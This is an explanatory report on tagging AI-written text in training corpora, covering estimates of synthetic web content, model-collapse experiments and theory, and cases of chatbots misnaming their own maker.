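# Tagging synthetic text in training corpora and its effects on model self-knowledge

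## What are synthetic text, provenance tags and model self-knowledge?

Synthetic text is text that a language model wrote or substantially rewrote. Developers generate some of it to train other models. Much of the rest is on ordinary web pages, usually unlabeled. Language models learn largely from web text, so each new generation learns partly from text that earlier ones wrote.

A provenance tag is a token, string or metadata field that records where a training document came from. In this report, it records whether a language model wrote the document and perhaps which one. Two concerns motivate interest in these tags. First, repeated training on model outputs can reduce quality or diversity, an effect that researchers call model collapse. Second, a chatbot may learn to describe its own name, maker and habits partly from other chatbots' writing.

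### Prediction and the stages of training

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that really does come next gets a higher probability. For a document with tokens x₁, x₂, … xₙ, training lowers the loss

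L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all positions t in the document. Nothing in this formula separates a human author from a machine. Authorship still bears on the prediction, because people and models write differently. For an ideal predictor, the probability of the next token is a weighted average:

p(next) = π · p(next | a model wrote this) + (1 − π) · p(next | a person wrote this),

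where π is the probability, given the text so far, that a model wrote the document. A reliable tag at the top would settle π before the first word. Without one, the predictor has only style and content to go on, and a real model approximates the calculation at best.

Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining is the long stage of broad text prediction, now on trillions of tokens. Midtraining continues the same kind of prediction for a shorter time on text that the developers selected. These two stages produce a base model, which continues whatever document it receives and has no fixed character. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant by training it on example conversations and rewarding the answers developers prefer. Developers can also teach it a name during this stage. Pretraining text contains little information about the new model, since nearly all of it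 was written before the model existed. But it does contain a lot of text about the model's predecessors and competitors, and a lot written by them.

### Four kinds of synthetic text

One kind of synthetic text is a document that a model writes from scratch. For example, a developer might prompt a large model for a textbook chapter on photosynthesis and train another model on the result. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) traces the practice to Tiny Stories, a set of simplified stories that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote in 2023, and to Microsoft's small Phi models, which were trained on a mix of synthetic and web text. Cosmopedia, an open collection, holds more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories, all written by Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct.

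To produce rephrased web text, a model, often a small one, turns an existing page into questions and answers or a cleaner explanatory passage, so that most of the facts come from the source and the wording comes from the model. Rephrasing is cheaper than generation from scratch, and developers have used it on a much larger scale. The current Cosmopedia has about 27 billion tokens, while the rephrased collection that DatologyAI took from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC as a baseline has 1.5 trillion. DatologyAI says that rephrasing had become the dominant method by 2025, and that the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 had all reported heavy use of it or clear gains from it. DatologyAI also supplied its own rephrased text as one part of the seven-trillion-token corpus for Arcee AI's AFM-4.5B. Developers are drawn to rephrased text because it speeds up training. In DatologyAI's tests, an eight-billion-parameter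 model needed 23.2 billion tokens of a mixture containing the company's rephrased text to match what 180 billion tokens of plain web text achieved. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a stake in that result, but the list of adopters suggests that others see a benefit too.

Assistant transcripts are records of conversations between a user and a chatbot. Developers produce them in bulk for post-training, sometimes by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Users also paste them into forums and blogs, and they can end up in pretraining data from there. Transcripts belong in their own category because the chatbot in them speaks openly as an AI. Its "I" refers to a particular assistant, and a model that trains on the transcript learns to continue in that voice.

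The remaining synthetic text is unlabelled AI writing from the web, such as product descriptions, news items, travel guides and business blogs. Nobody made it for training, and the developer who collects it typically doesn't know which model or prompt produced it, or even that a model was involved.

All four categories have unclear boundaries. Suppose a student drafts an essay and asks a model to edit it. If the model corrects a few verb endings, hardly anyone would call the essay synthetic. If it rewrites every sentence and keeps only the order of the argument, most of the tokens are the model's, but the ideas are still the student's. The amount of editing can fall anywhere between these two cases, and the word "substantially" in the definition does not specify how much makes a text synthetic.

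Detection tools do not settle which texts count as synthetic either. For a collection named AITDNA, recruited authors wrote 258 English essays and scientific texts together with current language models, which contributed 77% of the tokens in the median text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran two detectors on these texts. Open Pangram, a classifier trained on labelled examples, flagged 94.2% of them. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, flagged 34.1%. The choice of definition can matter even more than the choice of tool. Law (2025), in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, reported a count by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, which found some AI-generated content in 74.2% of pages new in April 2025. Gandon (2026), in a message to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing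 list, gave the breakdown as 2.5% purely AI, 25.8% purely human and 71.7% mixed. The synthetic share of the same 900,000 pages is therefore 2.5% if only purely AI pages count, or 74.2% if any AI content is enough.

### How much web text is synthetic

The overall share of synthetic pages in a web crawl, which includes old pages, is easy to confuse with the share among newly published pages. The share among new pages is higher because no pages from before late 2022 dilute it. A developer who starts from a fresh crawl is working with the overall share.

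The most careful estimate of that share comes from Visokay and colleagues. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive and a main source of pretraining text, spanning January 2019 to August 2026. They ran the detector Open Pangram on every page and Binoculars on the pages containing English. They estimated false-positive rates from the snapshots before 2022, when almost no web text came from language models, and miss rates from labelled benchmarks. Using a statistical model to correct the raw detections for these errors, they estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, compared with 4.6 in 2023 and 2024.

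The share varies widely around this average. It was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com addresses and around 6% on .edu and .gov. It was 11.6% among the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% among the least linked, which are mostly small businesses, local organizations and personal pages. A corpus that favors universities and well-known institutions should therefore contain less synthetic text than the raw crawl, though the share of pages doesn't directly give the share of training tokens.

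There is some reason to doubt the narrow interval. In the team's fitted model, Binoculars separated human from machine text on real web pages hardly better than chance, so the estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram. The data alone can't distinguish a change after 2022 in how often Open Pangram misses AI text from a change in the amount of AI text, so the team relies entirely on a prior assumption to separate them.

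A second estimate for the same summer is far lower. In the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in the July 2026 crawl. They too used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, with 10,000 random pages from each of 49 crawls, but they reported the raw share of flagged pages without correcting for error.

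Machine-written pages that the detector missed explain only a little of the gap between 10% and 32.8%. Visokay and colleagues put Open Pangram's detection rate at about 72.5% for fully machine-written English text outside its training data. Judging from Pew's earliest crawls, its false-positive rate was around 1%. Correcting Pew's figure with those two numbers gives (10 − 1) / (72.5 − 1), or roughly 13%. The calculation is rough because the two teams set the detector's cut-off differently. Visokay and colleagues' setting flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, so it was evidently looser. Pew also scored the whole body text of each page, whereas Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of it. It is unclear how much each difference contributes to the gap. For English pages in mid-2026, the evidence supports a machine-written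 share anywhere from a tenth to a third.

Estimates for new pages are higher. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, took monthly samples of English pages from the Internet Archive and ran a commercial Pangram detector on the longest paragraph of each. By mid-2025, the detector classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew Research Center also found 35% among pages in the July 2026 crawl with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, and it presents the two findings as comparable. They are less comparable than that suggests, because Pew's figure pools more than three years of pages and only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date.

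The highest recent estimate covers only articles. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the search-marketing firm Graphite, averages the results of three detectors on 55,400 English articles. It classifies 49.9% of articles from the first quarter of 2026 as primarily AI-generated, almost the same share as in early 2025. The AI-generated share of the whole web can still rise while the share of new articles stays flat, because new pages keep adding to older ones, fewer of which are AI-generated. The plateau does not readily explain why that rise has sped up, and pages other than articles may be responsible. Graphite's detectors also found little mixed authorship. Pangram classified 1.9% of the articles as AI-assisted and GPTZero classified 6.4% as mixed, whereas Ahrefs had reported 71.7%. More than a quarter of Graphite's articles predate ChatGPT, which lowers its figures, but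 not nearly enough to explain the gap.

These figures are all measurements, subject to detector error, but the best-known number in this area is a projection. Europol's *Facing Reality*, a 2022 report on deepfakes, cited an expert estimate that "as much as 90 %" of online content might be synthetic by 2026. This was an upper bound that covered images and video as well as text. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reported it as an estimate that 90% of online content would come from AI. The measured share of pages in August 2026 was about a quarter.

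A measured figure can also be mistaken for an extrapolation. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) describes a figure of about 74% for April 2025 as an extrapolation, although Ahrefs had reported a count of that size for that month. The paper then fits exponential growth to a series that starts at 5% in January 2023 and ends with this figure. If extended, the curve would pass 100% around the middle of 2025.

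### What a tag can record, and where

The simplest tag records only whether a model or a person wrote the text. Because so much text mixes the two, a score or an estimate of the model-written share would often be more accurate. A more specific tag names the model, which distinguishes one system's writing from another's. The most detailed tag adds the prompt or the purpose, for instance "forum post, rephrased as questions and answers".

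How much of a provenance tag a developer can fill in depends on the kind of text. For generated and rephrased documents, the developer ran the model and can write a complete tag by keeping records. For a crawled page, the developer usually has only a detector's score, so some tags will be false whatever the cut-off.

Developers also choose where to put the tag. It can be ordinary text in the document, such as an opening line that credits a chatbot. The model then trains on the tag like any other words and may later produce it in its own output. The tag can instead go in a masked prefix, which the model still receives as context. Developers leave the tag's tokens out of the loss, a technique called loss masking, so training never pushes the model to write the tag. Finally, the tag can exist only in the dataset's records, where people can use it to filter, count or reweight documents. It then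 affects the model only through those decisions.

The tag's position in the document also matters, because language models usually predict text from left to right. A tag at the top can inform the prediction of every later token, while a tag at the bottom can't inform the prediction of the text before it. If the developer leaves a bottom tag unmasked, it trains the model to guess the author from the text. These effects follow from the training objective, but experiments are needed to measure how strongly real models respond to a tag.

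### Kinds of self-knowledge

Self-knowledge here means that a language model is accurate about itself, whether or not it is conscious. The term covers several abilities, and a model can have some of them without the others.

The simplest form of model self-knowledge is the ability to give one's own name and maker. These facts are fixed, and anyone can check the answer. It is harder for a model to state which release it is, when its training data ends, whether it can search the web, and how well it handles a given task. Some of these facts change after training, when a developer connects the model to new tools, so an answer that was once correct can become outdated.

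Knowledge of dispositions is knowledge of how one will act. A model might state that it refuses certain requests, or that it does not give in when a user insists on a wrong answer. To check such a statement, someone has to put the model in that situation and compare what it does with what it predicted. Recognizing one's own text is a separate skill, which could be tested by showing a model several passages and asking which one it wrote. A model could pass that test and still name the wrong company as its maker, or fail the test and name the right one.

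Some tags could help with more of these abilities than others. A tag that only separates human from machine text doesn't help a model tell its own writing from a competitor's. A tag that names the model that produced the text could in principle help with that, and also with learning the names and makers of models. This is an inference from what the tags contain, not an experimental result.

A correct self-report can also be pure memorization. If post-training includes a thousand conversations in which the assistant gives its name and maker, the model will repeat both without any inner access, much as it repeats the capital of France. A different model trained on the same conversations would give the same answer, even though it would be false. Similarly, a model trained on documents describing an honest assistant may describe itself as honest whether or not it behaves that way. Better evidence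 of access would come from a change that no training text describes. For example, a developer could alter how often a model takes risks by training it on examples that never mention risk. If the model's description of its own caution then changed with its behavior, memorized text about itself would not be enough to explain the description.

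## Does unmarked synthetic text make models worse?

The mechanism behind model collapse doesn't depend on language, and a bell curve shows it more clearly than a chatbot does.

### How the loss builds up

Suppose that a normal distribution with variance σ² stands for human text. The first model draws n samples from it and fits a new normal distribution to them, using the sample's mean and the average squared distance from that mean. The second model draws n samples from the first model's distribution and fits another, and so on. The average squared distance tends to come out slightly too small, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. Its expected value is (1 − 1/n) times the variance of the distribution that produced the sample. After t generations, the expected variance is therefore

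σ² (1 − 1/n)^t.

With n = 100 samples per generation, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average, so about 37% of the original variance remains after 100 generations (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). With a million samples per generation, 99.99% would remain after the same number of generations.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias but does not prevent the collapse. Each generation then multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly 1. Over many generations the product drifts toward zero in almost every run, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average from falling. For n = 100, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, proves almost sure convergence for this kind of repeated fitting. The collapse occurs unless the sample size grows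 fast enough from one generation to the next or the old data stay in the training set.

Rare material disappears first. If a phrase occurs once per million sentences, a random sample of a million sentences misses it about 37% of the time. A model that only counted phrases in that sample would give the missing phrase zero probability and never write it. Real language models leave some probability for phrases they have not seen, so the loss is more gradual.

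Sampling is only one source of error. A model may also be unable to represent the distribution it trains on, and its mistakes then enter the next model's training data. Decoding rules, which choose each token from the model's probabilities, can add further error. Most favor likely tokens, so even a perfect model would produce text with too few unlikely ones.

### The first experiments and the effect of decoding

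Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named model collapse, and their 2024 article in Nature is the usual starting point on the subject. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They then had the model generate a synthetic version of the dataset by continuing passages from it, trained the next generation on that version, and repeated the cycle. They measured each generation's perplexity on real text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When no original data remained after the first round, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance degraded only slightly. In the best-known output, the ninth generation continued a passage about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-colored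 tails.

The severity of this result depends heavily on the decoding rule. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, ran a similar experiment with six decoding rules and two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. They cut Wikipedia articles into chunks of 512 tokens, kept the first half of each chunk, and had the model write the second. With beam search, which Shumailov's team had used and which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole, SmolLM2's perplexity rose from 13.4 to 88.9 over nine further generations. With pure sampling, which picks each token in proportion to its probability, it rose only to 14.8. Pure sampling harmed GPT-2 more, raising its perplexity from 29.3 to 58.6. Sampling only from the 50 most likely tokens at each step raised it to 48.4.

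Drayson and colleagues note that developers rarely use beam search for open-ended writing. The most dramatic results therefore come from two unusual conditions, decoding with beam search and training only on synthetic text.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

Most theory of model collapse uses linear regression, where a model predicts a number from d input features. Each generation labels T examples with the previous model's predictions plus fresh noise of variance σ², and the next model trains on those examples alone. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, restate the standard formula for the error of the n-th model:

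E = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n.

Each round adds the same amount of error, without limit.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues changed one assumption in 2024. In their version each generation adds its examples to the old ones, and the next model trains on everything, including the original human data. Generation i then contributes only one of i batches, which dilutes its noise. The noise adds 1/i² as much to the error as it would if the model trained on that batch alone:

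E ≤ σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < σ²d / (T − d − 1) × π²/6.

The error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times that of the first model, however many generations follow. The proof assumes uncorrelated features of equal variance, more examples than features in each batch, and noise that stays the same size. It also assumes that the training set grows without limit, so the tenth model trains on ten times as much data as the first. When Drayson and colleagues held the size of the training set roughly fixed, mixing in text from older generations made no significant difference.

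The first term of the sum in the bound is the first model's whole error, so no later model improves on the first, even with ten times the data, though ten times as much human data would have cut the error to roughly a tenth.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied this failure to improve directly. They looked at a single round of training on n examples, of which a share p₂ is synthetic. The synthetic examples follow a slightly wrong rule, and c² measures how far its predictions lie from the correct ones on average. When n is much larger than the number of features, the error on real data is approximately

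E ≈ σ²d/n + p₂²c².

The first term shrinks as the dataset size n grows, but the second doesn't depend on n, so the error levels off unless the synthetic share goes to zero. Dohmatob and colleagues stress that as little as 1% synthetic data can have this effect.

The formula also implies that the effect is small when the synthetic share is low. At a share of 1%, the floor is one ten-thousandth of c². If c² equals the noise σ², the floor matches the ordinary error only once the dataset has 10,000 examples per feature. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 24% for web pages in August 2026, and at that level about 17 examples per feature would be enough. These figures apply to regression, and nobody knows what c² would be for a web crawl. The calculation also holds c² fixed, although newer models may write text closer to human text.

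The derivation does not depend on who or what wrote the data. The paper calls data "synthetic" if its distribution differs from the test distribution, so a biased human source would produce the same floor. The paper's language-model experiment happens to illustrate this, because both datasets came from models and the difference between them was one of quality. The "real" data were children's stories written by Mixtral, a large model, and the "synthetic" data were imitations by GPT-2. Even moderate amounts of the imitations slowed the gains from additional training data, although the experiment did not reach the predicted plateau.

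Gerstgrasser's result and Dohmatob's are compatible because they define collapse differently. An error that stays bounded but stops improving counts as avoided collapse under Gerstgrasser's definition and as strong collapse under Dohmatob's. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected to this confusion in 2025, when they counted eight definitions in the literature, some of which conflict. Collapse can mean that rare material vanishes, that error grows without limit, or that more data no longer helps. Drayson and colleagues use a still weaker criterion, under which a model has collapsed if adding synthetic data makes it worse than it would be if trained on the human samples alone.

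Schaeffer and colleagues also argued that many experiments use unrealistic conditions, such as purely synthetic training sets. With that criticism in mind, Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, designed a test that added new human text at every stage while the newest model rewrote all the older data. The human share fell from 100% at the first stage to about 15% at the sixth. They could not reliably observe collapse in their small Llama and Gemma models with fewer than six stages. The test still involves fine-tuning finished models, but it suggests that a modest supply of new human text delays collapse considerably.

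### Evidence from pretraining

Developers have a more immediate concern with the next training run than with what happens after nine generations. Synthetic text can help or hurt that run, depending on the kind of text.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled comparison, based on training more than 1,000 language models. At larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same validation loss five to ten times faster than ordinary web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than ordinary web text. Textbook-style text alone gave notably higher loss in many domains, especially when the training budget was small. The best share of synthetic text varied with model size and data budget but settled at around 30% for rephrased text. Kang and colleagues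 describe their evidence on model collapse as mixed. They saw no degradation from rephrased text at foreseeable scales, but mixtures with generated textbooks showed the patterns that collapse theory predicts. These results cover only one round of training on synthetic data.

Zhu and colleagues found some harm from textbook-style synthetic text in every mixture they tried. They trained small models from scratch on 50 billion tokens each, combining Cosmopedia, the synthetic text, with Dolma, an open corpus that they treated as human-written. GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 24.3 after training on Dolma alone and 46.1 after training on Cosmopedia alone. For three mixtures with increasing shares of Cosmopedia, it was 25.9, 27.6 and 30.7, so most of the damage came from removing the last of the human text. The mixture with the least synthetic text slightly improved perplexity on research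 preprints, from 22.3 to 21.9.

Cosmopedia's narrow range helps explain why training on it made models worse. When Zhu and colleagues scored documents with the larger model Llama-3-8B, human documents had perplexities from 1 to more than 100, while nearly all the synthetic ones stayed below 14. Selecting the synthetic documents that most resembled human text did not remove the difference, because the collection contained too few unusual documents.

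*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* reports that replacing 40% of a plain web corpus with the same collection, Cosmopedia, raised an eight-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on 14 benchmarks from 56.6% to 58.6%. Part of the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues comes from what the two teams measured. Perplexity on varied human writing depends on how well a model predicts everything people write, including the oddities, while benchmarks with school-style questions test knowledge that textbooks state plainly. The choice of measure can't explain all of the disagreement, because Zhu and colleagues also saw a decline on general downstream tasks. They also used much smaller models and a different web corpus.

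DatologyAI's own rephrased text did better still, at 63.7%, but some of that gain came from filtering, because the company started from carefully selected web pages and compared the result with a barely filtered corpus. A smaller experiment separates the two effects better. It used ten billion tokens of high-quality web text. Training on all of it twice gave 45.5% accuracy, while replacing the second pass with rephrased versions of the same text gave 49.2%. The company also tried plain continuations, in which a model reads part of a document and continues it in the same style, much as in the collapse experiments. Training on continuations gave 46.2%, the same as training on an equal amount of additional human text. One round of such text therefore did no visible harm, though the model that wrote it had been trained on far more than ten billion tokens and may have added knowledge from that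 training.

The favorable results all involve text that a developer generated on purpose. Far fewer experiments address unlabelled AI writing from the web. Barbaro, Dyka and Palumbo studied it in FineWeb, a large open collection of filtered web pages. They used UncovAI's detector to find generated pages, then compared pretraining on the unmodified collection, on a version without those pages, and on a version without part of the human text. They conclude that the synthetic data "seems to deteriorate" the model's capabilities and that a smaller, human-only dataset works better.

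This test is the closest match to a developer's situation, but it can't show that machine authorship caused the harm. A detector may flag thin product descriptions and repetitive business blogs more often than other pages, and removing those could improve a model regardless of who wrote them. A stricter test would compare flagged pages with human-written pages of similar topic and quality.

### Easy to predict, hard to continue from

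Models predict synthetic text well, but low loss can be a misleading sign that the text is harmless. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why by separating the two roles of every token in a training document. A token is first a target, which the model learns to predict from the preceding text, and then context, which the model uses to predict everything after it. The loss at a token's own position reflects only its role as a target.

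To separate the roles, Yuan and colleagues corrupted about 10% of the tokens in a training corpus, either only in the targets, only in the context, or in both. They compared random wrong tokens with plausible ones, which a small language model had chosen to fit the preceding text. A GPT-2 model trained on clean text had an average loss of 4.0 on the original tokens, 6.6 on the plausible replacements and 17.4 on the random ones.

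They then trained models on each version and measured the increase in loss on clean text. Plausible replacements did less damage than random ones as targets, the words the model was trained to predict, but more damage as context for later predictions. This reversal held for three model families, for models from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and at a corruption rate of 3%, where the differences were smaller. A likely explanation is that a model can learn to ignore an obviously wrong word, while a plausible one distorts its later predictions. A better fit to the preceding text did no harm as context when the replacement also fit the words that followed.

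Yuan and colleagues extended the idea to passages. They let a model continue a human document for 32 tokens, then switched back to the original text. As decoding moved from pure sampling to always choosing the most likely token, the average loss on the generated tokens fell from 3.5 to 1.2. The loss on the first human token afterwards rose above its normal level by 8.7 with pure sampling and by 9.6 when the model always chose the most likely token, compared with only 6.4 when random tokens took the passage's place. Loss is logarithmic, so an increase of 6.4 means the correct token receives roughly 600 times less probability, and 9.6 means nearly 15,000 times less. In training, too, generated passages were less harmful than random tokens as targets but more harmful as context.

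Nothing outside the model tests a generated passage. In human writing, a sentence has to fit its subject and the argument still to come. A model picks each token to fit the preceding text, then picks later tokens to fit that choice, so the text is always self-consistent.

The spliced documents are a harsher test than most real documents, however, because the human text after each splice was written to follow different words. A person who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into an essay will usually write the next sentence to fit it, and a fully synthetic page has no human text after it. The experiment shows that easily predicted text can be poor context, but it does not measure how much damage ordinary AI-written pages do.

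### What knowing the source would buy

A developer who knows which documents are synthetic can remove them, give them less weight, or keep them and tell the model they are synthetic. Research on model collapse has examined the first two options much more than the third.

Dohmatob and colleagues analyzed how to weight real and synthetic examples when it is known which are which. In their regression model, any fixed positive weight on synthetic examples keeps the error above some minimum. As the dataset grows, the best weight for those examples approaches zero, which amounts to removing them. They also tested training in rounds, where each model learns from a mixture of real and synthetic data and then generates better synthetic data for the next round. This restored the normal rate of improvement but consistently did worse than training on the real data alone.

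A small change to their equations shows how a tag could differ from a weight. Their model has one set of coefficients for all examples, so it must compromise between the correct rule and the slightly wrong one. If each synthetic example carried a marker and the model could fit a separate correction for marked examples, it would no longer need to compromise, and the error floor would disappear. But if the correction could take any value, the marked examples would provide no information about the correct rule. The error would be about σ²d/(p₁n), where p₁ is the human share, exactly as if the developer had deleted the marked examples. With 24% synthetic data, that is about 1.3 times the error from the same number of purely human examples. A tag can beat removal only if the model treats the two rules as mostly alike and keeps the correction small. This follows from the algebra, but experiments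 would need to test whether large language models behave this way.

In practice, one can only guess whether a person or a model wrote a web page. Drayson and colleagues therefore trained a detector that estimates the probability q that a model wrote a text. They then randomly sampled a new training set, choosing each text with probability proportional to (1 − q)^b. Texts that were probably human-written could appear up to ten times, while those that were probably synthetic seldom appeared. The exponent b corrected for the detector's tendency to classify too much text as synthetic.

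They tested this over repeated rounds of fine-tuning, each mixing human Wikipedia text with the latest model's output. The mix was half human and half synthetic. When the synthetic text came from pure sampling, training GPT-2 on the resampled sets gave a final perplexity 25.7% lower than training on all the text. When it came from sampling only from the 50 most likely tokens, the improvement was 4.5%. For SmolLM2, the improvements were 1.5% and 2.5% under the two decoding rules they tried. Resampling prevented the round-to-round decline in quality that otherwise occurred.

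Training on the resampled sets also worked better than training on a perfectly filtered "oracle" set with no synthetic text. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. Training length may also have contributed, because their method draws one and a half times as many samples as the pool contains, while perfect filtering leaves only half the pool. The experiments fine-tuned models with at most 360 million parameters on untagged text.

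Other methods get some of the benefit without information about the source. *Learning by Surprise* (2024) selects the documents that a model finds hardest to predict. Across several datasets and models, this worked as well against collapse as approaches that rely on human-written text. Shabgahi and colleagues changed the loss instead, so that tokens the model already predicts with high confidence no longer count. Their models could train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. Zhu and colleagues edited human documents, replacing only tokens to which a model gave a probability of at least 99%. They proved for linear regression that the error then stays bounded.

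If predictability causes much of the damage, a developer can act on it directly and may not need to know who wrote a document. But predictability is an imperfect substitute for provenance. A multiplication table is correct even though it is easy to predict, and a biography invented by a chatbot may be hard to predict.

Knowing that a machine wrote a statement is of limited use, because the statement may still be true. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) study this problem in *Language Generation with Replay*, using an abstract game. A generator sees examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid ones, while an adversary may insert the generator's own past outputs into the stream. The generator can recognize a string it produced before, but it can't tell whether the string is a real example or a replay of its own mistake. In the strictest version of the task, it can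 succeed by ignoring all such strings, an idealized form of data cleaning, and also limiting its early outputs. For some weaker goals, there are languages that a generator can handle only if its outputs are not replayed. A trustworthy record of where each example came from would distinguish real examples from replayed mistakes.

Removing all synthetic text from a pretraining corpus would also discard the rephrased documents that sped up training for Kang and colleagues. Giving synthetic text a lower weight keeps some of their value, but a single weight reduces the influence of careful rewrites as much as that of automated product pages. Tagging keeps all the text and lets the model learn how the sources differ. It adds a few tokens per document, and its value depends on whether the model uses the tag.

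Yuan and colleagues ran the closest test in this literature. They knew exactly which tokens were plausible replacements and compared two ways of using that knowledge. Masking the loss on those tokens recovered none of the damage. GPT-2 ended up slightly worse than with no intervention, and SmolLM2 was about level. The other method kept every token in the loss and added a learned signal to the input that marked the replaced tokens as unreliable. This recovered 39% of the damage for GPT-2 and 41% for SmolLM2, because later predictions could take the signal into account, as they could with a tag at the top of a document.

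The comparison favors marking suspect tokens for the model over merely not training on them, but the markers were always correct and applied to single wrong words in human text. A provenance tag would cover whole documents, most of them coherent and many of them accurate, and a detector would sometimes assign it wrongly. Collapse studies mostly vary the mixture, the sampling, the weights or the loss rather than testing such tags. None of the experiments described here compares pretraining on the same synthetic documents with and without a statement of who wrote them. Machine translation has a closer precedent, since developers have long marked training sentences that a model back-translated.

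## Why do some models say they are another company's model?

A model trained on an assistant's transcripts can learn the assistant's name and maker along with its style, even when another company made that assistant. Researchers use the term "identity confusion" for cases where a model falsely says that it is another model or that another developer made it.

In an early example from December 2023, just after Google released Gemini-Pro, a user of the Chinese social network Weibo reported that the model had introduced itself in Chinese as Wenxin, the model of the search company Baidu. The conversation took place on Poe, a platform that hosts many companies' chatbots. According to 21CTO's *Why Did Google’s Gemini‑Pro Claim to Be Baidu’s Model in Chinese Chats?*, Gemini-Pro also named Baidu's Li Yanhong as its founder, with no earlier conversation to prompt it. Testers got the same answer through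 Google's own services, which makes it less likely that Poe caused it by adding instructions or connecting the user to the wrong model. Java High-Performance Architecture's *Is Google Gemini Echoing Baidu?*, a blog post that describes one such test from December 16, suggests that Google had cleaned its Chinese training text with Wenxin's outputs. But the post also reports that Gemini answered as Xiaomi's voice assistant when users addressed it by that assistant's name. A model with no firm name of its own in Chinese might take on other assistants' names without any special connection to Baidu.

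DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has repeatedly called itself ChatGPT. A journalist got this answer from DeepSeek's chatbot and described it in TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT*. A March 2026 survey, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, found that DeepSeek-V3 still gave another model's name in 16% of its answers. One of its reasoning traces read "As ChatGPT, I should respond accordingly."

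More recent cases often involve Claude, the assistant made by the American company Anthropic. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, reportedly identified itself as Claude in June 2026. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a better-documented case. In the March survey, it introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi" and gave a wrong name in 39% of its answers.

### How common wrong names are

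Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of the problem in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*. They found identity confusion in 7 of the 27 models they tested (25.93%). To check whether the confused models were copies, they compared each one's outputs with those of the model it named. Versions of the same model tend to produce similar outputs, but these outputs differed, so Li and colleagues concluded that the wrong names came from hallucination rather than reuse or replication.

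The comparison rules out the crudest form of copying, in which a company puts its own label on someone else's model, but it doesn't rule out distillation. A model that learned from a million ChatGPT answers, along with trillions of tokens of other text, could still write quite differently from ChatGPT. "Hallucination" also describes the error without explaining why the model gives one name rather than another. Li and colleagues offer a fuller explanation elsewhere in the paper. If a developer does not teach a model its name during fine-tuning, the model relies on its pretraining text, which mentions many other models.

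The largest survey, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, covered 190 models in August 2026. It asked each model eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages, five times each. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but only about 8% of all answers contained one. The median model gave a wrong name in less than 1% of its answers, so a few models with high rates account for much of the total. English questions produced the fewest wrong names and Japanese questions the most.

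Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, tested 16 models under more pressure. An AI agent asked each model indirect questions about its origins, with up to three follow-up questions if the model evaded them. Each model went through 120 conversations, or 90 if it could not read images. A second AI model judged the answers. The rate of direct false statements ranged from 0% to 82%. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rate, followed by Qwen3.5-Plus at 74%, Step-3.5-Flash at 66% and Kimi-K2.5 at 61%. GPT-5.4-Nano, Grok-4.1-fast and Llama-3.3-70B were close to zero. Including hedged and role-played answers, the highest rate was 96%.

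Models that misidentified their maker most often named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Eleven of the 16 models tested came from Chinese developers. None was a Claude model, so the test could not show whether Claude makes the same mistake. The August survey included Claude models, some of which called themselves Qwen or DeepSeek.

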